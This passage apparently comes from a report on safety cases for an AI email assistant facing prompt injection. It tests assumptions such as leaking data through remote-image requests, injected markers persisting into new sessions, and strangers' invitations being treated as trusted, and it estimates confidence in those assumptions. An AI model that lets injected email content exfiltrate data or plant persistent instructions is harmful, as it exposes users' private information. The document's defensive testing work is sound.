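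| The attacker sees only permitted calls | Record network traffic while the assistant reads and summarizes email | A request for a remote image |
| A new session keeps nothing from untrusted content | Put a harmless marker in an email and search the next session for it | The marker reappears |
| Strangers cannot write to trusted sources | Send invitations and contact details from an unknown account | The assistant treats them as trusted |

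These tests are more informative than sending another hundred emails asking for the account number. Each has a definite target, and testers can break an assumption in a copy of the system to check that the test detects it.

The case should also state how confident the developer is in each assumption. The fence theorem makes seven assumptions about the software. If each had an independent 95% chance of holding, all seven would hold with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%. If testing raised each chance to 99%, that would rise to about 93%. These numbers are illustrative too, and they are a floor on the chance that the system is safe, since it may be safe even when an assumption fails.

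The case needs separate entries for harms the theorem doesn't cover. For misleading summaries, the developer can offer only results from testing the assistant with and without its defenses. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer should list in the case the tasks the assistant must not perform. Because the developer wants a favorable answer, someone independent should review the whole argument.

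Böhme argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. A safety case makes this practical because a successful attack must contradict a stated assumption, reveal an error in the reasoning, or cause a harm that the case left out. The developer then knows which part to revise. The developer should also record in the case when each safeguard is expected to make a measurable difference. Safeguards that never do can then be removed, which keeps them from piling up as Herley describes.
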